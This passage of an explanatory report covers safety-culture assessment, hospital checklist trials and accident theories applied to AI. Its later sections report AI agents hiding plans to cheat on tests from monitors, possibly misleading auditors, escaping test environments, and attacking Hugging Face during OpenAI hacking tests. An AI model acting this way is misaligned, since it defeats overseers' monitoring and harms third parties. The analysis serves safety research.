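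The gas did not catch fire. Most people left by helicopter, and about 35 stayed to regain control (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). They broke several safety rules, restored the main power and eventually stopped the flow with drilling mud, a heavy fluid that holds down the pressure in a well.

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found that people had failed to follow requirements, assessed the risks badly and left the well without adequate barriers, and that managers had not been involved enough. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey with two investigations of the blow-out and found that the survey described the platform very differently from the investigations. Managers who had relied on the survey would have had little reason to expect such serious problems.

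One explanation is that the survey asked for general opinions, whereas the blow-out resulted from decisions about one well. A small group's scores can also have little effect on an average. If 190 people give safety a score of 4 and ten people planning a dangerous job give it a 2, the average is still 3.9.

The investigators may not have described the culture accurately either, since with hindsight they may have picked out weaknesses that other platforms shared. The recovery also makes it hard to give the platform a single score. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame a culture that subordinated safety-critical work to business performance, but they credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. The crew broke rules in doing so, and a survey that treated every broken rule as a sign of poor culture would have counted this against them.

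A good survey result preceded the near-disaster at Snorre A, but one case is not enough to tell how often that happens or whether low scores are more common before serious events.

### Other ways to assess a culture

An assessor can also talk to people and watch them work, examine past decisions, or follow what happens to the concerns that workers report.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
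|---|---|---|
| Interviews and observation | Why people depart from a rule, and whether work matches managers' descriptions | It is slow, and people may act differently when watched |
| Audits of decisions | What managers did when safety cost time or money | The records may leave out the real reasons |
| Counts of reports raised and acted on | Whether people speak up and whether managers respond | The totals are easy to misread or manipulate |

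In the Norwegian rail assessment, interviews and questionnaires gave different results, and Rolfsen argued that questionnaires alone were not enough. If someone says that managers put safety first, an interviewer can ask for an example. The person may describe a delayed start-up or be unable to think of an example.

The IAEA expected vague questions to produce reassuring answers. It predicted that everyone in the industry would say, "But this is what we do already". It therefore listed more specific questions, such as how often production interferes with scheduled training and whether managers can name changes that followed from a safety review.

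An auditor can answer some of these questions from records. The auditor should choose decisions at random, including those that ended well, to avoid judging only by results. An audit at NASA before the Challenger accident could have shown that a manager had waived the same launch constraint flight after flight, so the constraint was not preventing launches. It would not have shown that the next flight would fail.

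Reports of hazards are useful only if someone follows them up. Suppose workers at one site raise 300 concerns in a year and managers resolve 30, while workers at another raise 120 and managers resolve 96. The first site may be more dangerous, or its workers may be more willing to speak up. But those workers may stop reporting if so few concerns are resolved. If they raise only 100 the next year, a manager who looks only at the total could mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. Managers can also increase the proportion resolved by dealing with trivial concerns first, so an assessor should check the most serious ones separately.

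These methods reflect what people do more closely than an opinion survey does, but it is just as hard to test whether they predict disasters, because disasters are rare. Assessors can compare the results with the survey's and investigate disagreements, such as high scores for openness at a site where nobody reports anything.

### Is "poor culture" only a label?

Critics say that people use "poor safety culture" to describe an organisation after an accident and then treat the description as an explanation. There is some truth in this. *Safety culture in nuclear installations*, a summary of a 1995 conference, says that for many years people used the term "safety culture" mainly to identify a lack of it.

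The later Chernobyl reports strengthen this criticism. By 1992 INSAG had learned that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rules, and that the reactor's design was more to blame than INSAG had thought. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) still attributed the accident to "deficient safety culture", and extended the term to Soviet designers and regulators. The phrase could fit both explanations because it did not specify what anyone had done.

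A Soviet report reproduced in the same volume says that psychologists found Chernobyl's staff no better or worse than those at other nuclear plants. INSAG also assumed that the plant's practices were typical. A culture shared by many plants could have made an accident more likely at all of them, but it cannot explain why this reactor exploded and the others did not.

The best reply to critics of the term "safety culture" is to replace it with specific practices. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that the control rods in the plant's type of reactor, also used at Chernobyl, could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Nobody corrected the rods or made sure that other plants understood the danger. An inspector could have found both failures before the 1986 Chernobyl accident without judging anyone's attitude.

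Practices can also be easier to change than attitudes. Schein (2014) describes hospitals where persuasion and rules had not made doctors wash their hands often enough. When someone finally asked why, the doctors said that washing was inconvenient and took too much time. In response, hospitals installed easy-to-use hand-washing dispensers. A hospital can count how often doctors use the dispensers, whether or not the doctors' underlying assumptions have changed.

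In a study published in 2002, Zohar tested a similar approach at an equipment maintenance centre. He gave some supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety, based on interviews with their workers. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not. In the feedback groups, minor injuries fell, workers used earplugs more, and climate scores improved. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a single survey, though it concerns minor injuries at one workplace.

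Changes made in one place may not spread through a large company. In May 2010 Statoil had a serious well incident on another platform, Gullfaks C, and the regulator ordered it to investigate further. IRIS, a Norwegian research institute, had to examine why measures introduced after earlier incidents, including the Snorre A blow-out, had not worked as intended on Gullfaks C.

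## Can the theories be tested, and what did hospital trials show?

An oil company such as Statoil can hardly test its safety measures by experiment, because serious well incidents are too rare. Hospitals have a much better chance, because infections and complications are common enough to count before and after a change. From the late 1990s, hospitals borrowed team briefings, checklists and other practices from aviation and high-reliability organisations, and researchers measured patient outcomes.

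### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a surgical team performs 1,000 operations without a death. If the true risk were 3 in 1,000 per operation, the chance of such a run would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher risk would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore treat 3 in 1,000 as the upper limit of the risk, with 95% confidence. If n independent operations pass without a death, the limit p is:

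- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p ≈ 3/n

The second line, known as the *rule of three*, follows from the first because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

Many good safety records look less impressive under this rule. Thirty years without a disaster at one plant rules out only a risk above about 10% a year. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 plant-years without a disaster. An industry with 400 plants would need 75 years to reach that total, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

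Comparing two ways of working takes even more data. Suppose a new practice halves the death rate in surgery from 1.5% to 0.75%. Researchers would need about 3,100 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a new practice instead halved a plant's one-in-10,000 yearly risk of disaster, they would need about 470,000 plant-years in each group.

### Theories that rarely compete

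The theories are hard to test partly because major accidents are rare. Most of the theories also lack comparison groups, and terms such as "inadequate control" and "high-reliability organisation" can fit any outcome.

Researchers have tested parts of the theories. The Halden study checked predictions of operators' errors, Wolf compared refineries, and students compared STPA with older methods. But none of these studies tested whether organisations that adopt a theory have fewer disasters.

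Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, argue that the field has stagnated. They use the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard, that a line of research makes progress if its new theories make new predictions and some of these turn out to be true. By this standard, they consider STAMP stalled. Many researchers have applied STAMP and FRAM, but nobody has found a case where the two make different testable predictions. Regulators of railways, aircraft and nuclear plants also rely on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but hardly anyone has investigated whether they make systems safer.

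Rae and colleagues want researchers to study everyday work instead of accidents, and to watch it directly rather than rely on surveys. For example, a researcher who thinks that a manager's behaviour prevents accidents by improving workers' knowledge could measure both the behaviour and the knowledge. Rae and colleagues accept that it is probably impossible to test directly whether better knowledge reduces accidents. That is a serious limitation, because a practice can change how people work without making anyone safer.

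They overstate the case when they say safety science has no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety to another. Zohar's experiment with supervisors provided some evidence, at least for minor injuries. The hospital studies provided more, because researchers could measure both the practice and the harm.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Patients in intensive care often have a central venous catheter, a tube in a large vein through which staff give drugs and take measurements. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes an attempt to prevent these infections in about 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid placing catheters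 in the groin where possible and remove those that patients no longer needed. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues were supposed to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency, so, like the sailor who can halt flight operations, they could stop work when stopping was usually safe.

According to *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, an American government summary, the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (One patient with a catheter for one day counts as one catheter-day.) The raw rate fell by 82%, but Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction using a statistical model.

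The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The median could reach zero while infections continued, because a unit with 500 catheter-days in that time would have about a 50% chance of recording no infections even if its true rate were 1.4 per 1,000. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show how far infections would have fallen anyway.

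England tried to repeat the result between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that the infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, although units varied a good deal in how they detected and reported infections. Units joined in stages, and infections were also falling in those still waiting to join, which served as a comparison. Julian Bion and colleagues, who evaluated the programme in 2013, found that the decline did not speed up after staff were trained.

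A likely reason is that staff already knew the recommended practices and widely used them. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that researchers who visited some of the units found this on every one they observed, including two outside the programme. On 11 of the 17 participating units, the main or only response was to set up a system for collecting infection data. The English result is therefore evidence that the programme added little, but it doesn't show that clean hands and chlorhexidine are useless. Those practices may have helped cause the decline that was already under way.

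### The surgical checklist

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item checklist for the World Health Organization in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and where to operate, introduce themselves by name, discuss what could go wrong and count the sponges and needles.

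The researchers compared 3,733 patients before hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that continued without the checklist.

It is also unclear how the checklist produced such a large effect. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether teams carried out six safety measures. At one hospital in a rich country, teams did all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. This may be due to better communication, which the six measures did not cover, or to the *Hawthorne effect*, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them. The improvement is easier to understand at a hospital in a poorer country, where the share of patients who received antibiotics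 correctly rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with 106,370 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

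The checklist may still have had an effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the small fall in deaths was real, about 60 fewer people died over three months. But the study makes it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths in Ontario, as it seemed to in the eight hospitals.

Canadian supporters of the checklist, including members of the original research team, criticised the study's methods and conclusions through the healthcare publisher Longwoods. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* questions whether hospitals used the checklist as fully as they claimed. Together, the hospitals had reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. At a Dutch hospital that also made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

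The Dutch patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had much lower odds of death than patients before the change, while those whose teams did not complete it had no such improvement. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this difference. A team trying to save a patient who is bleeding to death may skip the checklist, and the patient may die for reasons unrelated to the omission.

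Two other explanations for the Ontario result fit the evidence less well. One is that there were fewer deaths to prevent, because over 60% of the operations there were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But deaths did not fall significantly among patients who stayed in hospital either. The other is that hospitals lacked enthusiasm for the checklist, but those that adopted it early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than the rest.

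Urbach and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested the checklist in a randomised trial. Arvid Haugen and colleagues published one in 2015, in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The trial is good evidence that a checklist can prevent complications when hospitals introduce it carefully, but a government that only requires hospitals to use one may achieve much less.

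### Can a hospital become a high-reliability organisation?

Some hospitals have tried to adopt the principles of high reliability as a set, through training, leadership programmes and new ways of reporting errors. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies published since 2016. They found 3,305 records but only 11 studies that met their criteria. An earlier review covering all industries had found five.

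Morales and colleagues conclude that high-reliability programmes are linked to fewer harmful events, but they did not assess the quality of the studies they reviewed. One of the most favourable of these followed 32 American children's hospitals for three years. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care, but the study had no comparison group.

Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed children's hospitals about how far they had adopted high-reliability practices. The overall score had no significant relationship with serious harm, although hospitals that scored higher on safety culture had less of it. Only 25 of the 95 invited sites were in the final analysis. Randall and colleagues also tested several parts of the score, which made it more likely that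 one would appear to matter by chance.

The strongest comparison in the review is a 2025 study of the US veterans' health system by Sawyer and colleagues. They compared the first 18 facilities to introduce a high-reliability programme with 121 others. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events, and their survey scores for teamwork rose by 4.87 points, compared with 4.41 elsewhere. The groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events. Harm that was less serious rose slightly at the 18 facilities and fell at the others.

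Morales and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects better reporting. That is plausible, but then a fall in reported harm at another hospital could reflect worse reporting. Serious events are also rare, so 18 facilities may have been too few to reveal a modest benefit. The review's discussion lists another veterans' hospital among the places where serious events fell, but the review's own results show no significant change there.

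Hospitals also differ from aircraft carriers in ways that could make the principles harder to apply. A carrier's crew can see at once whether a landing has succeeded. A surgeon may not hear about an infection that appears after the patient goes home, and a patient who is already very ill can die after faultless care. Hospital staff may therefore not recognise small failures, which makes it harder to learn from them.

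Tamuz and Harrison (2006), in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, used both high-reliability theory and Perrow's theory to examine five common hospital practices. They found that double-checking a drug dose can have the weakness Sagan described, because each nurse may leave some of the work to the other. A computer system for ordering drugs prevents some errors but tightens the coupling between the order and the patient, so a rare mistake can spread before anyone stops it. They also thought that training staff to speak up would work only if the hospital's culture changed enough for senior doctors to listen.

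### Has overall harm fallen?

A hospital can prevent one type of infection and still harm just as many patients in other ways. Researchers check for this by reading samples of patient records and counting every kind of harm from medical care. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2010) did this at ten hospitals in North Carolina, which they chose because its hospitals had been especially active in patient safety. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions between 2002 and 2007, with no significant improvement.

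Later national figures are more encouraging. Noel Eldridge and colleagues (2022) found that between 2010 and 2019, harmful events fell by roughly a third among American patients admitted for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. But David Bates and colleagues (2023) still found at least one harmful event in nearly 24% of the admissions they examined at 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Reviewers judged about a quarter of these events preventable.

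The Massachusetts and North Carolina figures do not show whether care improved between the two studies, because the researchers identified harm in different ways. Eldridge's figures are better evidence of a trend, since they come from one monitoring system. But hospitals also changed their drugs, equipment and record-keeping during those years, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from practices borrowed from aviation or aircraft carriers.

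## Do accident theories fit AI systems?

Hospitals borrowed safety practices from aviation, and some researchers want developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to do the same. Much of the current debate concerns *large language models*, programs that learn to answer questions and follow instructions by training on huge collections of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people type questions to one of these models. An *AI agent* is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a bank account.

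### Is AI prone to normal accidents?

Researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI before chatbots became popular. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody can fully trace how a trained network reaches its output, and some systems act too fast for a person to stop them. Extra monitors and fail-safes could also fail in unexpected ways. Maas allowed for exceptions, such as algorithms that help courts decide sentences, where people act on the output slowly enough to have a chance of noticing errors.

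Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy also applied Perrow's framework in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), and warned that AI systems were becoming more complex. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a newsletter summary of their essay, pointed out that language models had mostly been loosely coupled to other systems. That began to change when OpenAI let ChatGPT use plug-ins, which connect it to other services.

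"AI" is therefore too broad a category to place on Perrow's chart. The table applies his two tests to three ways of using a language model. Like his chart, it relies on judgement rather than measurement.

| Use | What is complex | What is tightly coupled | What slack remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | How the model produces an answer | Very little, if a person reads the answer before acting | The user can check the answer, and the company can restore an earlier version |
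| One model in many products | Each product combines the model with different data and tools | One fault or update can reach many products at once | Companies can delay an update, change models or require approval for risky actions |
| Many agents acting at once | Agents react to one another in ways nobody planned | One agent's action can immediately affect the next agent | Operators can limit the rate of actions, pause the agents or undo changes |

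In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and agree with them too readily. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), OpenAI thought that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. That is an unplanned interaction of the kind Perrow described, but the coupling was loose, because people could ignore the flattery and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. It did so within days, though this was too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

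A weakness in a model can do more damage when many products depend on that model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread among computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Products can also create hidden connections. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an email caused Microsoft's office assistant to reveal a user's sensitive information without the user knowing. The assistant connected messages from strangers to private data, much as parts that were not designed to be connected let oil reach the engine room on Perrow's tanker.

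Whether an AI product is tightly coupled depends on what it can do without waiting for approval. If an assistant only drafts a payment, the payment can wait until someone approves it. If the assistant sends the payment itself, the only slack is the bank's ability to reverse it.

On 6 May 2010, many automated trading programs acting at once helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. These programs were not language models, but the case shows that even a very short pause can restore some slack.

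Human approval may provide less slack than it appears to. If 200 agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes, a single reviewer has three seconds per request. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who has to approve every action may start approving them without proper review.

Recent research has focused on groups of agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) introduces the term *Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon* for the point where individually reliable agents become unstable as a group. *EAIR* (2026) cites a study that identified 15 such risks, including conformity and behaviour resembling collusion, and found that safeguards on each agent did not prevent them. This finding supports Perrow's view that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system, but it does not show how often groups of agents will cause serious accidents.

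*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to explain which interactions matter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but it does not show what part complexity or tight coupling played. An accident in a complex system is not automatically a normal accident, since Perrow himself excluded Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl.

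### Can developers specify what a model should do?

An engineer can write a rule that train doors must not open while the train is moving and test whether the controller obeys it, but nobody can write an equally complete rule for a helpful answer. So developers train a model on examples and reward the outputs they prefer, and the reward may not match what they want. In one case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets because that scored more points than finishing the race.

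*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious example. An American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It predicted costs as its developers had intended, but cost was the wrong measure of need.

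This fits Leveson's control model well, because Mars Polar Lander also followed requirements that were wrong. But the remedy is harder to apply to a language model. NASA could have added a line to the lander's software and checked its effect. A developer who adds an instruction to a language model still has to find out how reliably the model follows it, and cannot test every situation in advance.

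### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Errors can also build up over a long task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives this as one reason agents are harder to manage than software that follows fixed rules. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

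Patel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI agents, propose having several models do each step and vote. If five models are each wrong 5% of the time and err independently, a majority will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. If all five shared a tenth of their errors, the figure would rise to about 0.6%. Patel and colleagues also analyse correlated errors, but their main calculation assumes independence.

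Measurements suggest that different language models do not make errors independently. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies built them.

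Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer, and the test will mark it as an error. The results also come mostly from multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how often a model used as a monitor would miss a dangerous action.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that a model used as a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore measure how many errors the two share, rather than assume that models from different suppliers fail independently. A second model may still catch many errors, just as voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

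### What if something is looking for the holes?

Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random. A capable agent pursuing a goal may look for a way past whatever blocks it, so chance is a poor guide to the risk.

Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers, each of which lets it through once in 100 tries. If the barriers are independent and the agent has to pass all three in a single try, it will need about a million tries on average. If it can tell which barrier stopped it and keep its progress, it will need about 100 tries at each, or 300 in total. Engineers can restore some of the protection by limiting tries and treating each failed try as an alarm.

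Voting systems have a similar weakness. Patel and colleagues assume that a faulty model is wrong but not hostile, so a group of three can outvote one faulty member. Computer scientists showed in 1982 that a system generally needs four members to tolerate one that may behave in any way, including maliciously.

Training can also remove the evidence monitors need. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which this reasoning showed that an agent planned to cheat on a programming test. When researchers penalised such reasoning during training, the agent could learn to cheat without writing down its plan. Employees who expect punishment for errors may similarly stop reporting them, but an AI developer can accidentally cause similar concealment while trying to improve a model's behaviour.

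### STPA inside an AI company

Leveson's methods may adapt better than the Swiss cheese model because they do not assume that accidents begin with a random failure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies one of these methods, STPA, to an agent that helps an AI company with its research and has access to confidential code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so other models monitor the agent's work and a human auditor inspects anything suspicious.

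Mylius included both the company's staff and the software in the control structure. He concentrated on one of 18 listed hazards, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. He then chose four unsafe control actions and asked what could cause each. The table shows some of these causes alongside similar problems from earlier accidents.

| Kind of cause | Example in Mylius's analysis | Similar earlier problem |
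|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers resist | NASA's safety staff lacked real independence |
| Technical | A bug leaves information in the agent's memory after a reset | Mars Polar Lander's software stored a false signal |
| Feedback | Nobody checks whether the reset worked | A light at Three Mile Island showed the command to close a valve, not its position |
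| Human | The agent persuades the auditor that harmful work is safe | No close parallel in the accidents above |

An AI agent might try to mislead its auditor, as people have always been able to do but reactors and spacecraft have not. Mylius could still represent this problem in STPA, as a false belief in the auditor's process model and a channel through which the agent can influence the auditor. But STPA does not guarantee that analysts will think of every approach a more capable agent might take.

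The analysis shows that STPA can describe such a system, but does not show that using it makes one safer. Mylius worked from a published sketch of an imagined company and left out the testing that would happen before the agent was deployed. He compared his results with the sketch's safety argument, which was not meant to be exhaustive. He did not try another systematic method, and accepts that one might have found the same causes.

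Mylius recommends that a company try the method on a real system and record the resources it takes. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google thought that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of a service rather than an agent that might work against its operators.

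### Classifying agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose a way to investigate incidents after they happen, partly modelled on HFACS. They divide the causes into three groups:

- *System factors* are weaknesses in how developers trained or built the agent, such as poor training data or a bad standing instruction.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular task, such as unclear instructions, misleading information or more access than the agent needs.
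- *Cognitive errors* are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

In 2024, an agent with broad access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. An investigator could classify that access as a contextual factor and the decision to make the changes as a cognitive error. To find out why the agent made them, the investigator would need its activity log and, if available, its written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep these records because public databases of AI incidents usually lack them.

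The groups can overlap. For example, an agent's reward is part of its design but also defines its task. Raters using HFACS often disagreed about which causes were present, so investigators should test whether they classify the same incident in the same way before they compare totals. The word "cognitive" could also mislead investigators into assuming that a model makes errors for the same reasons as a pilot.

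### Does AI need a new theory of accidents?

Kroll and colleagues think that AI researchers too often treat AI as unlike any other technology and try to invent safety methods from scratch. They regard an AI system as an ordinary combination of software, people, organisations and incentives. In their view, a high test score measures only one component, so it cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Boeing made this mistake when it cited a control system's record on a military tanker as evidence that the system was safe on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently.

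Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow, but their main argument is closer to Turner's. They say that people usually knew about the hazards behind great disasters and failed to act. If AI accidents follow that pattern, better management could prevent many of them.

Kroll and colleagues disagree with, among others, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that a highly capable system with goals of its own would be a different kind of danger because, whatever its goal, it could usually achieve more by gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Unlike a reactor, such a system could respond to a new barrier by planning a way round it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and will become capable enough to overturn assumptions about what it cannot do. If so, developers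 may not be able to learn from one accident in time to prevent the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic harm from such a system "speculative", meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. They expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to reject it if it behaves badly. Such testing works less well if an agent behaves differently when tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. The Hugging Face attack also weakens their argument, because the agents did real damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

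Kroll and colleagues make a good case for starting with the older theories, since most of the causes Mylius found have clear precedents. But they reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself, partly because these draw attention away from existing systems. That argument is about priorities and doesn't show that the older theories would cover an agent with goals of its own. Computer security may supply some of what those theories lack, because security engineers already assume that an intelligent opponent will look for weaknesses, although they have less experience with an opponent that is also the system they are trying to use.

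### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help whichever view is right. They want governments to build *resilience*, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences for computer networks. Engineers can also restrict an individual AI system's access to what its task requires, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when a measurement passes a safe limit. In Perrow's terms, reversible actions and automatic stops loosen the coupling.

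The alternative is to restrict who can obtain powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this approach relies on a single barrier, which may not last because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies is quicker.

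They favour making powerful models widely available so that defenders can use them, but accept that this could make a system with dangerous goals harder to control. Resilience requires that society can recover from the first failure, which is reasonable to expect after a faulty payment or a brief network failure, but not after irreversible harm.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, which strengthens the case for preparing early. The Foundation for American Innovation points to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about 10% of the computers on the internet in November 1988. Five weeks later, officials announced a national team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. The team began with four part-time workers, and building a wider network of response teams took more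 than a decade.

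## Can AI developers work as high-reliability organisations?

Response teams limit the damage after an incident begins, but the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as *frontier developers*, are better placed to prevent one. Some critics want these companies to work more like nuclear plants or airports, but the organisations that became known for high reliability had advantages that AI companies may lack.

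### Conditions that helped

Most of the sites where researchers observed high reliability had well-understood hazards, stable technology, highly trained or long-serving staff, and no commercial rival about to overtake them. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme also had independent technical authorities.

Frontier developers are worse placed on all these counts. Their hazards are harder to foresee. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" made it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The technology is also changing quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving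 its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that no leading developer is much more than a decade old. Nobody at these companies can therefore match the 25 years that senior managers at Naval Reactors averaged in one programme. The companies also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. OpenAI said in late 2026 that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing its training, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report).

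### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
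| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
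| 19–20 July | Staff noticed suspicious internal activity and connected it to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents |

Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had called in the FBI before the two companies spoke, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI later said that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

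The record fits Turner's account of disasters best. The team knew about the message board in May, and the responders knew about it in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand its significance. Vaughan would call this structural secrecy.

There is also some evidence of normalization of deviance. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before, and "we always try to patch them". Trying to fix a fault is different from accepting it, but regular repairs can make it seem routine, as they did with foam damage at NASA. An investigator would need to know what the staff were thinking to decide whether this happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains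 essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

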